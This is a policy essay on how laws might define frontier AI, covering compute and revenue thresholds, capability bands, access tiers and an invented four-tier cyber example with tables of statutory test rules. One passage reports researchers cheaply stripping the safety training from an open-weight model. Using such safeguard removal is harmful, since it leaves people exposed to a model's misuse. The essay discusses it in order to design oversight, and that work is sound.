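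A compute threshold works as a filter only if few dangerous models fall below it. Pistillo and colleagues concede that specialised biology models may be dangerous even when trained with little compute. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which needed only a few weeks of training on 16 specialised chips. Ansari lists ways for developers of general-purpose models to stay below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Later testing can't catch these models, because the law doesn't require anyone to test models below the threshold. The law therefore needs another way to cover them, like the European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold.

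Some researchers would keep the threshold up to date by counting "effective" compute, which adjusts for improvements in algorithms. But calculating how much more efficient training has become requires choosing an ability to measure it by, which raises the same disagreement over tests.

### Within a year of the leaders

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The EU's test of high-impact capabilities also compares models with the most advanced ones, but it doesn't specify how close they have to be. The paper's definition is attractive because it depends on what a system can do, however its developer achieved it. It also covers systems as well as models, so tools and other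 software around a model count.

A one-year band covers a wide range of cybersecurity capability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute estimated that the length of tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, over 12 months, so a model at the bottom of the band could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the leader could. Newer models have exceeded the estimate, which would make the band even wider.

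The band would probably include many models that anyone can download. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that two open-weight models performed about as well on 70 cyber tasks as closed models released four to five months earlier.

Brundage and colleagues admit that the definition depends on the pace of progress, and warn that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. A similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shows this most clearly. It covers models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so no new model would qualify if progress stopped. The wording in *Frontier AI Auditing* might instead bring more systems into scope during a long slowdown, because weaker developers would have time to catch up with last year's best model. Neither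 change in coverage would reflect a change in how dangerous the models are.

The definition also doesn't cover a model that is weak overall but dangerous in one field. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a model meeting any one of them would be covered. They also expect any threshold to need revision.

### A definition that an agency keeps current

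The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, write a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risks. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) makes a similar proposal and argues that only the federal government can guarantee one current standard across the country. An agency that tests models can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new statute.

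David Sacks objects to any regulatory agency for AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that Sacks predicts models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and the United States would fall behind China. (The DMV, which licenses American drivers, is known for its queues.) Kahn replies that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that regulation isn't the main reason a few companies dominate car making. Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable if the agency has to approve each release, but CAISI could maintain a definition without approving anything.

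Predictability is a more serious problem for this design, because a company could begin training a model under one definition and finish under another. A transition period would help, but a long one would exempt the newest models from the updated rules. The Center for Data Innovation also leaves the hardest choices to CAISI, including which abilities count and how to measure them. CAISI would consult the companies that know most about these questions, but they also have the most to gain from a narrow definition.

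Sexton adds that rules written for models won't cover products such as OpenAI's Codex, because these are systems built around a model to let it operate a computer. If CAISI defined only dangerous models, it could miss an ability that appears when somebody connects a model to tools.

### Anthropic's lines for now

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, four months before its draft bill leaked. The framework would apply to companies that develop models needing more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. On capability, Anthropic says only that "it may make sense" to introduce a threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

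One duty does depend on capability. A covered developer would have to publish a system card when it released a model that was materially more capable than any it had deployed before in one of four risk areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Because the developer compares the model with its own earlier ones, nobody has to agree on an absolute level of danger. But a company could release a series of small improvements, none of them "material", that added up to a large one.

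The case for starting with compute and money is strongest where the government has the most power. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, argues that transparency is no longer sufficient and that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. A company should be able to tell in advance whether that power applies to it.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #173*, thinks that money is the real threshold and that the compute line is only there to identify companies that train models. He worried in June that people would fixate on the 10^25 figure, as Sacks later did. He also complains that the framework ignores models a company uses internally, which is partly wrong, because the company's six-monthly risk reports would have to cover internal models substantially riskier than its public ones.

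Mowshowitz's doubt about revision is harder to answer. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria every year, but he expects it to change nothing or to make haphazard changes. The framework sets no date or condition for introducing the capability threshold. Until an agency introduces it, small developers would have no duties under the framework, however dangerous their models. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company-size thresholds for this reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

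### Tiers for users

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes regulating who may use a capability. Anyone could download a system in the learning tier and use it anonymously. In the exploration tier, which covers more capable systems, users would have to register and operators would record users' activity. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and the weights would stay private.

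An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is for, and a combined measure of declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Each rating points to tier 1, 2 or 3, and the highest one counts:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_field, T_purpose and safety)

A developer therefore couldn't move a powerful model into the learning tier by calling it educational. But the rule can be too strict, because Toh and Jain put systems for operational use in aviation or defence in the top tier. A simple program that schedules aircraft maintenance could face the same access controls as a model that writes cyberattacks.

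Their main argument is that a company hosting a model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or repair a safeguard, but can no longer do so for copies of the weights that people have downloaded. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200. A regulator's test of the original model would have revealed little about the version without safeguards.

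A drawback of these proposals is that fewer people would control the most powerful systems. Kahn reports that Sacks, arguing against Amodei, called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Toh and Jain accept that their scheme concentrates capability, and that some developers abroad will publish their weights anyway. If open-weight models stay four to five months behind the best closed models, limiting access to the closed models gives defenders only that long to prepare, which is useful for repairing software but isn't a lasting barrier. The gap could also widen. AISI warns that its measurements don't show whether open-weight developers will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

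### An illustration: four cyber tiers and three invented models

Suppose a legislature sorted models into four tiers by what they can do in cybersecurity:

1. explain known software flaws
2. find new flaws
3. produce working attacks
4. complete an intrusion unaided

The first tier would carry no duties. In the second, the developer would have to report its test results to a regulator. In the third, it would also have to limit who could use the model without safeguards. The fourth would add government testing before release and strict protection of the weights.

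Three hypothetical companies have each trained a model. A rich company trained a large model inefficiently, and it can only explain known flaws. A startup trained a small model on the outputs of a leading one, using 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. This model writes working attacks but is mediocre at most other things. The third company's mid-sized model finds new flaws by itself and, with tools and a lot of compute for reasoning, can complete an intrusion without human help.

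| | Large, weak | Small, distilled | Mid-sized, strong with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Developer's yearly revenue | $3 billion | $20 million | $200 million |
| Lag behind the leaders on general tests | 14 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| **Does the rule cover it?** | | | |
| Compute above 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
| Compute above 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
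| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| Within a year of the leaders | No | No | Yes |
| **Functional tier** | | | |
| Tested without tools | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tested with tools | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The 10^26 line and the revenue line cover only the large, weak model, which is the least dangerous. Lowering the compute line to 10^25 also covers the mid-sized model. The relative definition covers the mid-sized model and leaves out the large one, but it misses the distilled model because general tests don't reveal its one dangerous skill. Anthropic's combined rule would cover the large model, and the mid-sized one only if its developer spent over $1 billion a year on research.

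The functional tiers sort all three models sensibly, provided someone tests the mid-sized one with tools. But the example favors these tiers because it assumes the regulator already knows what each model can do. The models are also extreme cases, so the table doesn't show how often the rules would give different results for real models.

### What a statutory tier has to specify

To make the fourth tier enforceable, legislators or an agency would have to answer six questions. The answers below are also invented, and others are possible.

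| Item | Possible rule for the fourth tier |
|---|---|
| Test | Intrusions into unpublished practice networks with active defenders |
| Tester | A government institute, or a licensed evaluator that the regulator picks at random |
| Configuration | Safeguards off, good tools, 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Margin of error | 40 attempts; the tier applies if at least four succeed |
| Retesting | Before release, after any major change, and every six months |
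| Appeal | A second evaluator's test within 30 days, then fast court review |

A legal tier defined by "completing an intrusion" would need to specify the network. AISI has a practice network called "The Last Ones", on which an attack takes 32 steps. AISI's networks have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a guarded company. A different kind of test measures how much a model helps people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. This more closely measures the danger from unskilled criminals, but the trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and at the pace AISI estimated, the ability of the leading models could nearly double in that time.

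Choosing the right tester achieves little if the tester cannot see enough of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes three levels, from questioning the model as an ordinary user would to examining its internal workings with full documentation, and a statute could name one of them. Brundage and colleagues also estimate that specialised safety evaluators for frontier AI employ only a few hundred people, so there would soon be too few to carry out a law that required deep testing of every model.

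In the example, the configuration alone determines whether the mid-sized model belongs in the second tier or the fourth. Real results also vary with the token budget. AISI found that letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, and the person running them needed no particular technical skill. In another set of tests, models completed about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when given larger budgets. If a statute fixed a small budget, tests would underestimate what a patient attacker could do, and any fixed figure would need to rise as tokens become cheaper.

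When a test allows only a few attempts, chance can easily put a model in the wrong tier. If the tier began at five successes in ten independent attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would reach it about 15 percent of the time, and a model with a rate of 60 percent would fall short about 17 percent of the time. If it began at four successes in 40 attempts, a model with a 20 percent success rate would fall short in fewer than 3 percent of tests, but a model with a 5 percent rate would reach the tier about one time in seven. Including some models with such low rates may be acceptable for hacking, because attackers can keep trying.

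A model can change between tests without getting a new name. An earlier version of Mythos Preview completed a practice network called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second practice network, which no model had done before. A law that required retesting only for new products might have missed the improvement. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A fixed deadline is a useful backstop, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a study finding that American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

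Appeals are simplest when the law covers too much. The maker of the large, weak model could submit its test results and ask for an exemption, and Brundage and colleagues suggest giving technically skilled regulators the power to grant one quickly. For disputes over penalties or blocked releases, Anthropic proposes fast court review. One of its options would let the government impose a restriction at once to address an imminent danger, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The startup with the distilled model has no reason to appeal against being left out, so the law would have to let somebody else, such as an employee or an outside researcher, ask the regulator to test the model.
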